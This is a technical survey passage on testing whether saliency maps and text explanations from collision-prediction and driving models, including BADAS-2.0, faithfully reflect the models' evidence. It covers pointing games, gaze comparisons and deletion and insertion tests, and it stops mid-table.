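The largest published comparison between a collision predictor's maps and marked hazards comes from Nexar. In the abstract of *Beyond the Beep*, which presents BADAS-2.0, Goldshmidt and colleagues claim that the model's heatmaps "localize which scene elements drive each prediction". Their evidence is the pointing game.

To make a heatmap, they take the self-attention weights from several late layers, which are layers 12 to 20 in the large model. The 16 input frames form eight time steps of two frames each, numbered $t$ = 0 to 7, and each step gets the weight

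$$w_t = \frac{e^{(t-7)/2}}{\sum_{t'} e^{(t'-7)/2}} .$$

The most recent quarter-second step gets about 40% of the total, and the oldest gets about 1%. Each layer then yields a map of 16 × 16 patches. The final heatmap is the average of these maps over the layers, enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This requires no extra training.

Annotators drew a box around the dangerous region in 1,894 clips. The table shows how often the highest point of the heatmap fell inside that box. It also gives the mean average precision (mAP) and the false positive rate on the 1,344 clips of the Nexar challenge. BADAS-1.0 and BADAS-2.0 use a large vision transformer (ViT-L), and the two Flash models are smaller versions for use inside a car.

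| Model | Parameters | Peak inside box | mAP | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADAS-1.0 | 300 million | 49.8% | 0.925 | 10.9% |
| BADAS-2.0 | 300 million | 52.4% | 0.940 | 4.6% |
| BADAS-2.0-Flash | 86 million | 72.1% | 0.941 | 9.7% |
| BADAS-2.0-Flash-Lite | 22 million | 69.8% | 0.933 | 12.2% |

The boxes cover 11.5% of the frame on average, so a random point would score 11.5%. All four models score far above that, so I think their attention is related to what is on the road.

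The comparison lacks a baseline that always picks the center of the image. A car about to be hit is often straight ahead, so this baseline could score far more than 11.5%. If half of the boxes contained the center, it would score 50%, and the large model's 52.4% would be barely better.

BADAS-2.0 and Flash have almost the same mAP, but their pointing scores differ by 20 percentage points, and the model with the lower pointing score has fewer than half as many false alarms. Either the two models reach similar accuracy from different evidence, or the heatmap describes one of them better than the other. The pointing game can't show which is true, because it doesn't use the risk score.

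Goldshmidt and colleagues attribute the gap to pretraining. Before training on collision labels, the smaller models learned to predict hidden parts of 2.25 million unlabeled driving videos, while the large model was pretrained on general video. This explanation is plausible, although the heatmaps also come from different layers (8 to 12 in Flash), which might account for some of the gap. If pretraining is the reason, much of the localization could already exist before the network learns anything about collisions. Computing the same heatmaps right after pretraining would test this, and a score near 70% would suggest that the maps mostly show where the traffic is.

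Another reason for caution is that the heatmap leaves out the last three or four of the large model's 24 layers, a branch that predicts what the scene will look like one second ahead, and the small network that turns everything into a risk score. Changing that small network could therefore change the score but not the heatmap.

To support the claim in the abstract, the team would have to change the highlighted region and check whether the risk score changed. The paper has no test that removes, masks or replaces anything. Its limitations section is more careful than its abstract and describes the heatmaps as a "post-hoc proxy". The pointing game supports a narrower claim, that the maps often highlight the hazard. Flash's maps do so in nearly three out of four clips.

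### Text explanations from BADAS-Reason

BADAS-Reason adds a sentence about the hazard and a short command such as "brake immediately". Goldshmidt and colleagues fine-tuned a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to write this text. They started with 8,680 dashcam videos that people had already described in their own words. BADAS-2.0 selected the frame with the highest risk score in each video and supplied boxes around the areas of high attention. Google's Gemini model then turned each description into one sentence of reasoning and a command of two to four words, which left 6,862 usable examples. Qwen learned to produce these texts from the cropped frame with the boxes drawn on it.

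On 887 held-out examples, fine-tuning cut perplexity from 14.25 to 1.84. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each word. The share of commands that exactly matched the human-derived ones rose from 12.2% to 43.6%. This probably understates the improvement, because a command with the same meaning but different wording counts as wrong.

Both numbers measure agreement with human descriptions. If BADAS raised the risk score because of a lead car's brake lights but the annotator wrote about a pedestrian, training would reward Qwen for writing about the pedestrian. Qwen receives only a chosen frame and some boxes from BADAS, without the internal features behind the score. Any uncertainty in the heatmaps carries over to the boxes. Qwen also can't observe how fast a gap is closing from a single frame, whereas BADAS had 16 frames to work with.

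The text can still reveal a little about BADAS. If the boxes surround an empty stretch of road, a reader would notice something odd from a sentence about that stretch. Keeping the frame and swapping in boxes from a different model is an easy way to test how much the boxes influence the text. If the text stays the same, it describes the scene and gives no information about BADAS's attention.

Testing the faithfulness of the text is harder. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) points out that tests for heatmaps depend on each score belonging to a particular part of the input. The words in a sentence don't correspond to parts of the input in this way and can mention things that aren't there, so text needs its own tests. Goldshmidt and colleagues suggest that future work could generate text directly from the collision model's internal representations, so that explanations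 would be "causally grounded in the same features that drove the risk score".

### Crash videos and eye trackers

*Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents* (Karim, Li and Qin, 2022) was an early attempt to compare a crash predictor with drivers' gaze. The predictor combined a convolutional network with a recurrent one, which carries information from frame to frame. Twelve volunteers with three months to 18 years of driving experience watched 100 five-second dashcam videos, half of which contained a crash, and imagined that they were driving. An eye tracker recorded about 720,000 gaze points, or 144 per frame.

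The main measure was normalized scanpath saliency (NSS). To compute it, one rescales the model's map to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then averages its values at the pixels where people looked. Chance is 0, and a score of 1 means that people looked at places one standard deviation brighter than average. The team tested Grad-CAM and three variants of it on the same network:

| Method | NSS, crash videos | NSS, normal videos | KL, crash videos |
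|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.23 | 0.50 | 4.55 |
| XGrad-CAM | 1.23 | 0.50 | 4.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.13 | 0.86 | 12.75 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.10 | 0.04 | 13.13 |

Karim and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM explain the network's decisions best. But all four methods were applied to the same network and the same predictions. Choosing the method whose maps best match human gaze favors plausibility, and it would have led to the wrong choice if the network had relied on something that people ignored. The team also had no center baseline. In the photographs that Bylinskii and colleagues used, a blob at the center had an NSS of 0.92. That figure doesn't carry over directly to driving videos, but it makes 1.23 less remarkable.

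Karim and colleagues acknowledged that gaze is an imperfect reference. People look at one spot at a time and may miss something important, while a network can respond to several vehicles at once. The researchers also noted that people always have to look somewhere, so in the normal videos, where nothing is wrong, they look where they need to look to steer and follow the rules. Low agreement on those videos is therefore not evidence of a bad map.

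In *Mind the Gap*, Ryu and Wallraven (2026) studied people and models as an accident approached. They took 100 videos from the DADA-2000 driving dataset, half with accidents, and cut each into five overlapping two-second clips. The earliest clip began 6.5 seconds before the event and the last ended half a second before it. Thirty licensed drivers watched all 500 clips in random order and judged whether an accident was about to happen, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

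Five vision-language models from 2025 did the same task. Ryu and Wallraven scored people and models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for accident and normal clips. People's scores rose from 0.46 on the earliest clips to 0.88 on the last. The two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, scored higher than people at first, at 0.54 and 0.55, but reached only 0.62. The best open model, InternVL-3, rose from 0.43 to 0.56.

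Attention maps were available only for the three open models. Ryu and Wallraven used Input × Gradient, which multiplies each input value by the gradient of the output with respect to it. Because the resulting maps are sparse and patchy, they didn't compare pixels. They divided each frame into seven kinds of region, such as vehicles, people, road surface and sky, and ranked the regions by average attention per pixel. They then compared the model's ranking with the human one using Kendall's tau,

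$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{21},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of regions that both rankings put in the same order, $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders, and 21 is the number of pairs among seven regions.

Agreement between InternVL-3 and people was lower than agreement among people, and the gap stayed about the same in all five time windows. The model may have used different evidence, or Input × Gradient may have poorly identified the evidence it used. A fixed ranking with vehicles and people at the top might also have matched the drivers fairly well, but the main paper doesn't include one for comparison.

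Agreement with human attention had little relation to accuracy. Prompts such as "Pay special attention to the vehicle" improved the open models' F1 scores by about 7% but had no apparent effect on agreement. Ryu and Wallraven also compared agreement on videos where a model did well with agreement on those where it did badly, under three kinds of guidance and for both accident and normal videos. None of the three accident comparisons showed a significant difference, and only one of the three normal comparisons did. In that one, which used prompt guidance, tau averaged 0.481 when accuracy was high and 0.355 when it was low, a difference of a little over one pair of regions out of 21.

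The drivers' gaze maps were about as similar to each other on the earliest accident clips (a correlation of 0.72) as on the last ones (0.73), but agreement in their judgments rose sharply. Over all the videos, Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, went from 0.125 to 0.766. Some of the similarity in gaze must arise because every trial began at the center of the screen. Still, if people with similar gaze maps can disagree this much in their judgments, a map similar to theirs is weak evidence that a model is reasoning as a driver would.

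### When a map should disagree with people

Comparing maps with human gaze or marked hazards is still an easy way to catch large errors. A model that predicts collisions accurately on many kinds of road probably relies on other road users to some extent, so a faithful map should often highlight them. If the map keeps peaking on the sky or on the date stamp in the corner of the video, something is wrong with the model or the map, and a developer should find out which.

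Agreement may also be useful to a driver who hears an alarm, because a map that points to the danger could help even if the alarm had some other cause. The pointing game is a fair test of a heatmap used this way, as a hazard detector, but a developer who wants to know why the alarm went off needs other evidence.

A map that is faithful to the model may have to disagree with people. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* gives an example from photographs, in which a network's map for "sink" peaked on the faucet because sinks and faucets usually appear together. This counts as a miss, but if the network recognized sinks by their faucets, the map correctly showed what the network used. Other cues can't be marked with a box. For example, the whole picture changes when the driver of the camera car brakes hard, and a model could learn to treat that change as a sign of danger. In experiments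 with DRIVE, another accident predictor, accuracy rose as agreement with human gaze fell.

High agreement is just as ambiguous. A vehicle detector unconnected to BADAS might do very well in the pointing game by drawing boxes around nearby cars, but those boxes would explain nothing about BADAS's risk score.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, measured how making maps more human-like affects their faithfulness. They recorded the eye movements of people searching street scenes for vehicles, and used gaze data from an earlier experiment in which people named the objects in photographs. They then trained a method to combine a network's features and gradients into maps that resembled human attention. They measured faithfulness with deletion and insertion tests, removing or restoring the highlighted areas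 and recording how the output changed.

Maps that more closely resembled human gaze were more faithful for networks that detect vehicles and people in street scenes, but less faithful for networks that classify photographs. For the detectors, people's gaze maps generally identified what mattered to the network better than the standard gradient-based maps did.

One likely reason is that a detector has to locate each vehicle, which forces it to use roughly the pixels a person would look at. A classifier only has to get the label right, so it can use anything in the picture that correlates with the label. A collision predictor is more like a classifier, because it gives one score for the whole scene and nothing in its training requires that score to depend on the object a person would mark.

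## Removing image regions in the order a map ranks them

If a heatmap correctly shows what raised a risk score, removing its brightest regions should lower the score quickly. Deletion and insertion tests check this using the model's own output instead of a driver's gaze, so a map can do well by highlighting something no driver would look at, as long as the model relies on it. However, each removed region has to be replaced with something, and the result can depend more on the replacement than on the map.

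### How the tests work

A deletion test starts with the original image and its score. The tester divides the image into small regions, ranks them from brightest to darkest on the map, replaces the top few percent with something neutral such as black, and runs the model again. The process continues until nothing of the original is left. If $s_k$ is the score after $k$ of $n$ equal steps, the area under the resulting curve is

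$$\text{Area} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{s_{k-1}+s_k}{2}.$$

A small area means that the score fell early, so the map put the important regions first. Here is an invented case with four steps:

| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map's order | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.319 |
| Random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.544 |

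For the map's order, the averages of neighboring scores are 0.70, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.075, and a quarter of their sum gives an area under the curve of 0.319. The curves for the map's order and the random order must both start at 0.90 and end at 0.05, so they can differ only in between. Judging the map requires the random order for comparison, because every map gets a small area if the model's score drops sharply as soon as any part of the picture is removed.

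An insertion test starts with every region of the image replaced and restores the regions, brightest first. A larger area under the score curve indicates a better map. The test produces the same images, in reverse order, as a deletion test that removes the darkest regions first.

The two tests can disagree when a scene contains more evidence than the model needs. Suppose that either a pedestrian or a lead car's brake lights alone would keep the score at 0.90. Deleting only the pedestrian leaves the score unchanged, so the pedestrian looks irrelevant, but restoring only the pedestrian to an empty scene returns the score to 0.90.

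Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, remove patches in both orders and subtract one area from the other. A random ranking should score about 0, which makes the results easier to interpret.

### What to put in the hole

A street scene with half its patches blacked out is unlike anything in the training footage. When the model's score falls, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unfamiliar look of the image, and the curve looks the same in both cases. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) gave an image classifier images containing only the fill used to replace removed regions. Such an image should make all classes about equally likely, but for most of the usual fills the classifier predicted an object with high confidence.

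Black is an especially poor fill color for removed regions in traffic images. Painting a black car black changes very little, so the car would seem not to matter. Zhu, Wulff and colleagues (2024) raise this problem in *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* for integrated gradients, an explanation method that often compares the input with a black image. A large black patch might also resemble a dark vehicle close ahead and raise the risk score.

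One remedy is to retrain the model so that images with missing regions are familiar to it. In ROAR ("remove and retrain"), the tester removes the top-ranked regions from the training and test images, trains a new network on the altered training images and measures how much accuracy drops. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, note that several explanation methods did little better than a random ranking on this test.

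Retraining takes a lot of compute, because every map method and every removal level needs its own training run. It also tests a different network from the original. If the original relied on brake lights, a network trained without them can learn to use pedestrians instead. Its accuracy would stay about the same, so the brake lights would wrongly look unimportant to the original.

ROAD avoids retraining by filling each removed region with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, plus some noise, which keeps the image closer to a normal one. But the estimate can carry traces of a small object into the hole, and it fills a large hole with a smooth smear unlike a real photograph.

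Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the removed region with a realistic background. Picard and colleagues explain how this can fail, using the well-known example of a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map ranks the snow first, but the generative model replaces it with more snow, so the classifier's score doesn't fall. Removing the dog even adds snow to the image. A collision predictor that relied on wet asphalt would cause the same problem, because the generative model would naturally fill a hole in a wet road with more wet road.

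With transformers, another solution is to leave the pixels unchanged and block attention to the removed patches, which keeps their content out of the computation. This adds no artificial color or texture, but it doesn't work on convolutional networks, and a transformer trained only on complete images may still respond oddly when patches are missing. The smaller BADAS-2.0 models might handle missing patches better than most, because they were trained to predict hidden parts of videos before they were trained on collisions.

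### How the replacement changes the ranking of methods

A deletion test can favor different maps depending on what replaces the removed pixels, even if the model only adds up weighted pixel values. Suppose that the model's output is $2a + 4b$, where pixel $a$ has brightness 0.9 and pixel $b$ has brightness 0.6, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Painting $a$ black lowers the output by 1.8 and painting $b$ black lowers it by 2.4, so the test favors a map that ranks $b$ first. With mid-gray (0.5), the drops are 0.8 for $a$ and 0.4 for $b$, so the test favors a map that ranks $a$ first. Each map correctly ranks the pixels' effects for one of the two replacements.

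Picard and colleagues prove that for such linear models, replacing pixels with zero favors methods that rank pixels by weight times value. Several well-known methods do this, including occlusion, which covers each region in turn and records the change. For added noise, they conclude that methods ranking pixels by weight alone do best. The proof for noise seems to have a sign error. Their noise is never negative, so it raises the output most where the weight is largest, and the reverse of their ranking gives the lowest area. Their broader point still holds, because the best ranking depends only on the weights under noise, but also on the pixel values under zeros.

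The effect is large in real networks. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 explanation methods on ResNet50, a common image classifier, with over 2,000 photographs. They replaced deleted regions with single colors, noise and shuffled pixels, among other replacements. The methods' deletion rankings changed so much with the replacement that a researcher could choose one to suit a favorite method.

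Insertion gave a more stable ranking than deletion, but apparently because it starts from an image that is nothing like the training data and gives the best scores to methods that bring it back toward normal in the fewest steps. Picard and colleagues measured how far each image was from its nearest training example inside the network, and about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far away. Most of the deletion score came from the early steps, while the picture was still largely intact, so they consider deletion the more promising test if someone finds a good replacement for the removed regions. On a vision transformer, the insertion ranking was less stable than on ResNet50, and the deletion ranking was just as unreliable.

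Subtracting one area from the other, as Su and Luo do, doesn't solve the problem. An earlier study had found that a score of this kind was stable, but Picard and colleagues tried more replacements and the ranking changed again.

They propose searching for an image that brings the output of the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, and filling the removed regions with it. In their measurements, this filling removes more information than the usual ones for the same amount of strangeness. But each network needs its own filling, and the search may not find the best one.

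### The breast MRI study

Poolpol and colleagues compared replacements for removed image regions, using a transformer that classifies MRI scans of one breast as no lesion, benign or malignant. Each scan is a stack of slices. The network processes the slices one by one and then combines them with attention, much as a video model might combine frames. They trained it on 792 scans and tested the explanations on 116. The classifier was mediocre, with an accuracy of 0.57, though it was better at separating malignant scans from the rest.

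The study covers seven methods, including the familiar last-layer attention, attention rollout and Grad-CAM. The other four, like Grad-CAM, use gradients. Grad-SAM weights attention maps with them, while gradient attention rollout and GMAR use them in rollout. HiResCAM modifies Grad-CAM by multiplying features and gradients cell by cell instead of averaging the gradients first.

Poolpol and colleagues removed patches in steps of 5% and tried four replacements: black, white, the lowest intensity found in the scan, and masking inside the attention layers. Their black and white values were well outside the range of intensities in the test scans. The table gives the deletion areas for maps that each explain one chosen class, averaged over the three classes. It leaves out GMAR, for which the paper gives two different deletion areas with attention masking (0.412 and 0.445 for one version).

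| Ranking | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best map beat a random ranking by only 0.009, and their 95% confidence intervals overlapped. With attention masking, the gap was 0.176 and the intervals were far apart. A researcher who used only black patches would have concluded that none of these maps was very useful.

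The areas in the black column are all close to one third, probably because a few black patches were enough to make the network give the same output for every scan. Its three class probabilities would still add up to 1, so their average would be one third.

Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled choice, because it leaves the intensities in the scan unchanged. The best maps here are at least clearly better than chance, although a wide gap between methods doesn't prove that a test is correct. Filling the removed regions with the scan's lowest intensity gave almost as wide a gap (0.153), which means that much of the problem with black came from its extreme value. This fill is useful for convolutional networks, which have no attention layers to mask.

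Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were the best two under every replacement, but their order varied. Under attention masking, they tied over the full curve. Gradient attention rollout was slightly better over the first 30% of removals (0.110 against 0.117), and Grad-CAM was slightly better at insertion (0.637 against 0.621, with 0.505 for random).

### Maps tied to a class and maps that are not

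Last-layer attention and rollout scored 0.407 and 0.413 under attention masking, better than random but well behind the best gradient methods. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the gradient methods are tied to the output the test records. Poolpol and colleagues therefore averaged each gradient method's maps over all three classes to make a version that isn't tied to any one class.

| Method | Area, one class | Area, average of classes |
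|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| Last-layer attention | | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | | 0.413 |

Most of the advantage disappeared in the averaged versions. Grad-CAM lost the most and fell behind both attention methods. Much of the best methods' advantage therefore seems to come from information about which class to explain. The averaged versions also use absolute gradients, which may account for some of the loss. Poolpol and colleagues don't claim that averaging is the best way to compare the methods.

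Su and Luo's results fit this explanation. They compared rollout with three class-specific methods, one of them their own, by setting 196 patches to zero one at a time. On ImageNet, where photographs usually have one main object, rollout scored 0.27 on their difference measure and the other methods scored 0.34 to 0.38. On VOC photographs with two classes of object, rollout scored only 0.15 and the others 0.40 to 0.46. If a picture contains an elephant and a zebra, a single map can't rank the elephant first for the class "elephant" and the zebra first for the class "zebra".

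Attention maps have a similar problem in traffic scenes. They have no sign, so they don't show whether a region raises or lowers the risk score. If a map highlights both an oncoming car that raises the score and an empty lane that lowers it, removing both may leave the score about the same. Su and Luo's own method keeps the sign, so its maps distinguish evidence for an output from evidence against it.

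In the MRI study, rollout was no better than last-layer attention, even though rollout combines attention from every layer. Abnar and Zuidema found rollout much better on their grammatical task. The benefit evidently varies between networks, so a developer can't assume rollout will help with a new one.

The appearance of the maps was a poor guide to these scores. On a malignant scan shown by Poolpol and colleagues, all the class-specific maps highlight the lesion, but the areas for these methods ranged from 0.336 to about 0.45. On a scan without a lesion, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout look quite different, yet the two methods had the same area. Each picture shows one scan, while the scores are averages over many, so these comparisons suggest caution about judging maps by appearance but don't measure how well appearance predicts the scores.

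Poolpol and colleagues argue that the classifier's low accuracy doesn't invalidate the test, because an explanation should be faithful to a bad model too. They acknowledge that the ranking of methods might change with a stronger model or a different task.

### Comparing areas between models

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (introduced earlier for its account of rollout) compares different networks as well as different maps. Its main test uses wafer maps, small images that show which chips on a silicon wafer are defective. Each network gets a map method that suits its structure. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, the deletion areas on 198 wafers were:

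| Network and map | Fill with zeros | Fill with blur |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

Rollout on the vision transformer was far ahead when removed regions were set to zero, but almost last when they were blurred, and ResNet18 then came first. Zero is the natural choice here because it is the value of the background around a wafer. Blurring a small cluster of defects leaves a smudge that the network may still recognize, which lowers the score of a map that marks the cluster precisely. Blurring a distant pedestrian in a dashcam frame would have a similar effect, and dashcam frames have no natural background value to use instead.

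The numbers in each column are hard to compare because they come from different networks. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, point out that deletion curves are not directly comparable when models express confidence differently. In the invented case, the map's order had an area of 0.319. A second model whose scores were half as high at every step would have an area of 0.159 and seem twice as faithful, though its score falls in the same pattern. Jeanneret and colleagues rescale each model's average curve to run from 0 to 1 before computing the area, which gives both models 0.316.

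Comparing rankings within one network avoids much of the problem. Removing regions in random order and replacing them with zeros gave areas of 0.480 for ViT-Tiny, 0.498 for ResNet18 and 0.508 for DenseNet121. Rollout was therefore much better than chance on ViT-Tiny. Grad-CAM was no better than chance on ResNet18 and slightly worse on DenseNet121. On ResNet18, its maps had almost the same bright area in the upper left corner for every wafer, so it isn't surprising that they identified nothing useful.

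The audit also tested other maps on the vision transformer. Averaged over three training runs, rollout had an area of 0.211 and last-layer attention 0.367. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, about the same as chance. But Grad-CAM was one of the two best methods on the MRI transformer, so neither result justifies recommending for or against it in general.

RISE, a method that works with any network, produced the best maps on the wafers. It covers random parts of the image 4,000 times, records the score each time and averages the covering patterns, giving more weight to those that left the score high. Its deletion areas were between 0.091 and 0.130 for all four networks. RISE may have done well partly because it sets the covered pixels to zero, as the test does. That similarity doesn't always make it the best method, since RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on three of the four networks on MVTec, a collection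 of photographs of products and materials with and without defects.

The MVTec images also come with outlines of the real defects. Rollout maps on the vision transformer overlapped with those outlines more than Grad-CAM maps on the other networks (0.244 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.141 for the next best), yet they had the worst deletion area of the four, at 0.770. The pointing game used for BADAS-2.0 measures the same kind of overlap, so a model could do well in it even if its maps poorly rank the regions its score depends on. The MVTec results come from a single training run per network, and the deletion areas are again compared across different models.

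### Tests on driving models

No such test is available for the maps of BADAS, a collision predictor, but two studies have tested maps for networks that predict which driving actions are possible. Zhu and colleagues trained a vision transformer on BDD-OIA, the dataset used for the count of $10^{903}$ concept mappings. They compared raw last-layer attention with five methods that add gradients, the size of the value vectors or both, including two of their own. They removed up to 20% of each of 1,000 test frames, because the things that matter in a street scene usually take up little of the image. They removed patches in three ways: filling them with the image's average color, replacing their tokens with vectors of zeros, and masking them inside the attention layers.

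Raw attention came last every time. The best method was the main one Zhu and colleagues proposed. Its area was about 4% lower than raw attention's when patches were replaced with the average color, 6% lower with zero tokens and 9% lower with attention masking, which blocks attention to the patches. Masking the patches with the highest raw attention changed the predictions less than the other two replacements did, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that raw attention may be unreliable.

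This is direct evidence from driving against the simplest kind of attention map, but it has limitations. None of the six rankings is random, so the study shows that raw attention is worse than the alternatives but not whether it beats chance. The curves also record accuracy, meaning agreement with human labels, instead of the model's own score. Accuracy changes only when a predicted action flips, so removing a region could lower a score from 0.95 to 0.60 without affecting the area under the curve. If the original prediction was wrong, removing the evidence behind it can raise accuracy and count against a faithful map.

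In *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues avoided the last problem by comparing each prediction with the model's prediction for the unaltered clip. They used 500 two-frame clips, labeled for whether the driver could accelerate, steer left or steer right. They wanted to compare maps that rate individual pixels with maps that rate whole objects, such as vehicles, lanes and traffic lights.

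Objects come in different sizes, so removing the top three objects isn't comparable with removing the top three pixels. Zhang and colleagues compared the maps only when the same share of the image was hidden, from 1% to 60%, because all the objects together never covered more than about 60%. In the table, the share is in percent, so the areas can reach about 59, and lower areas are better.

| Network | Object map | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Plain gradients |
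|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN-18 | 30.94 | 32.01 | 41.10 | 44.27 |
| LRCN-50 | 40.01 | 42.18 | 47.30 | 46.37 |
| 3D-CNN | 33.41 | 38.97 | 38.64 | 39.37 |

The object maps had the highest fidelity on all three networks, but the test favors them. The method makes an object map by hiding each object in turn and measuring how much the prediction changes. The fidelity test then hides the top-ranked objects and measures the same thing. Zhang and colleagues point out this similarity and give it as the reason for the high fidelity. The test isn't completely circular, since it hides several objects at once while the map rates them one at a time.

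The covered regions also differ in shape. A rectangle over a whole car changes the image differently from the same number of scattered covered pixels, and a convolutional network may be more sensitive to one than the other. Hiding objects in a random order would show how much of the object maps' advantage comes from using rectangles. Neither driving study shows that its best maps are faithful in any absolute sense.

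Like the pointing game, these tests need a center baseline, here a fixed order that removes the center of the frame first. If an attention map does no better than this order, the map may correctly show that the model relies on the road ahead, but it adds no information about the particular clip.

### What video adds

A collision predictor receives many frames, so an object erased from one still appears in the next. Suppose a pedestrian covers six patches in each of the eight time steps that BADAS uses, or 48 of the 2,048 blocks. Erasing the six in the latest step leaves 42 blocks that still show the pedestrian, so the score may hardly change even if the pedestrian alone caused the alert. A hole in only one time step also looks like rapid motion, which could itself affect the score.

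Removing the same position from every time step prevents the flicker, but the pedestrian and the camera both move, so the removed region covers the pedestrian in some steps and bare road in others. This is hard to avoid with the BADAS-2.0 heatmap, because it merges the time steps into one map of 16 × 16 patches and doesn't rank the patches separately for each step. Zhang and colleagues could use occlusion on consecutive images because, they note, objects are much easier to follow from frame to frame than pixels. Their clips had only two frames, though, so there was little movement to follow. Erasing a tracked road user from the whole clip is a cleaner experiment, but it tests a particular object and not the map's full ranking.

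High scores cause a different problem. The last step of a typical predictor turns an unlimited number $z$ into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

If removing a region lowers $z$ from 6 to 4, the score $p$ falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. The same drop of 2 from $z = 1$ would lower $p$ from 0.73 to 0.27. In the final second before a crash, a good model's score may be so close to 1 that the first few removals appear to have no effect, whichever map is used to order them. Recording $z$ instead of $p$ makes those effects visible, and Picard and colleagues define deletion this way. Because $z$ has no fixed range, areas based on it need the rescaling that Jeanneret and colleagues use before they can be compared between models.

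Deleting regions from a low-risk clip can barely lower the score. If the score starts at 0.05 and stays there, the area is 0.05 for every ranking, which looks better than the best result on any crash clip. Including many such clips in an average hides differences between rankings. If there were nine of these clips for every crash clip like the invented one, the average area would be 0.077 for the map and 0.099 for a random order, compared with 0.319 and 0.544 on the crash clip alone. Testers should therefore report clips with a high score separately.

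When a model gives a real hazard a low risk score, the developer wants to know what kept the score down. A useful test would remove the regions that a signed map marks as lowering the score and check whether the score rises. An ordinary attention map can't rank regions this way.

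## Removing road users and altering attention

Developers often want to know something narrower than how well a map ranks every patch of a frame, such as whether the pedestrian at the curb triggered the alert. They can test this directly by erasing the pedestrian from the clip and running the model again. They can also leave the video unchanged and alter the model's attention weights. Researchers have tried both interventions on driving models.

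### Masking the regions that attention highlights

An early study, *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017), uses a network that predicts steering from a front camera. The network reduces each frame to a 10 × 20 grid and multiplies each cell's features by an attention weight it assigns to that cell. A recurrent network then computes the steering from the result.

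Kim and Canny tested whether the regions highlighted by an attention map affected the network's steering prediction. Their program enlarges the map to the size of the frame and scatters 500 random points over it, most densely where attention is high. A clustering algorithm groups points that are close together in the image and in time into blobs. The program then outlines each blob, sets the pixels inside it to zero and runs the network again. It keeps the blob on the map if the steering prediction gets worse and deletes it otherwise.

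It deleted 62% of the blobs on one dataset and 58% on another, so by this test more than half of the highlighted regions did not affect the steering. Kim and Canny explain that attention has to pick out everything that might matter, and that the final decision is made in later layers. For example, their network attended to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. The networks with attention steered about as accurately as a similar one without it (an average error of 2.44 to 2.56 degrees on one dataset, against 2.54), so a poor model doesn't explain the result.

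The percentages are rough. They count faint and bright blobs equally, and they depend on how large a change counts as an effect. As in deletion tests, the black patches themselves can change the model's output, which would make irrelevant blobs seem important. Masking can also miss important blobs. If either the left or the right lane line is enough to keep the car in its lane, masking one line at a time changes nothing, and the program deletes both from the map.

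### Removing one road user at a time

A blob can cover half a car and some of the road behind it, which makes the result hard to interpret. In *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, Li, Chan and Chen (2020) removed whole road users instead. They trained a network on Honda's recordings of everyday driving to predict from about one second of video whether the driver would go or stop. "Stop" includes yielding and swerving around something.

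When the network predicts a stop, the method looks for the cause as follows:

1. An object detector finds the vehicles and pedestrians, and a tracker links each one from frame to frame.
2. The program hides one of them in every frame and deletes it from the list of objects that the network receives.
3. The network computes a new score for "Go".
4. After repeating this for every road user, the program picks the one whose absence gave the highest "Go" score.

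If "Go" rises from 0.10 to 0.15 without the parked van and to 0.80 without the pedestrian, the method picks the pedestrian. The network hides an object using partial convolutions, layers that other researchers designed for inpainting. These layers take a mask along with the image and compute their output only from the unmasked pixels.

The team compared the chosen boxes with boxes that annotators had drawn around the cause of the driver's action. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over ten thresholds for how much the two boxes must overlap.

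| Method | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Predicted driver gaze | 16.8 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 21.3 |
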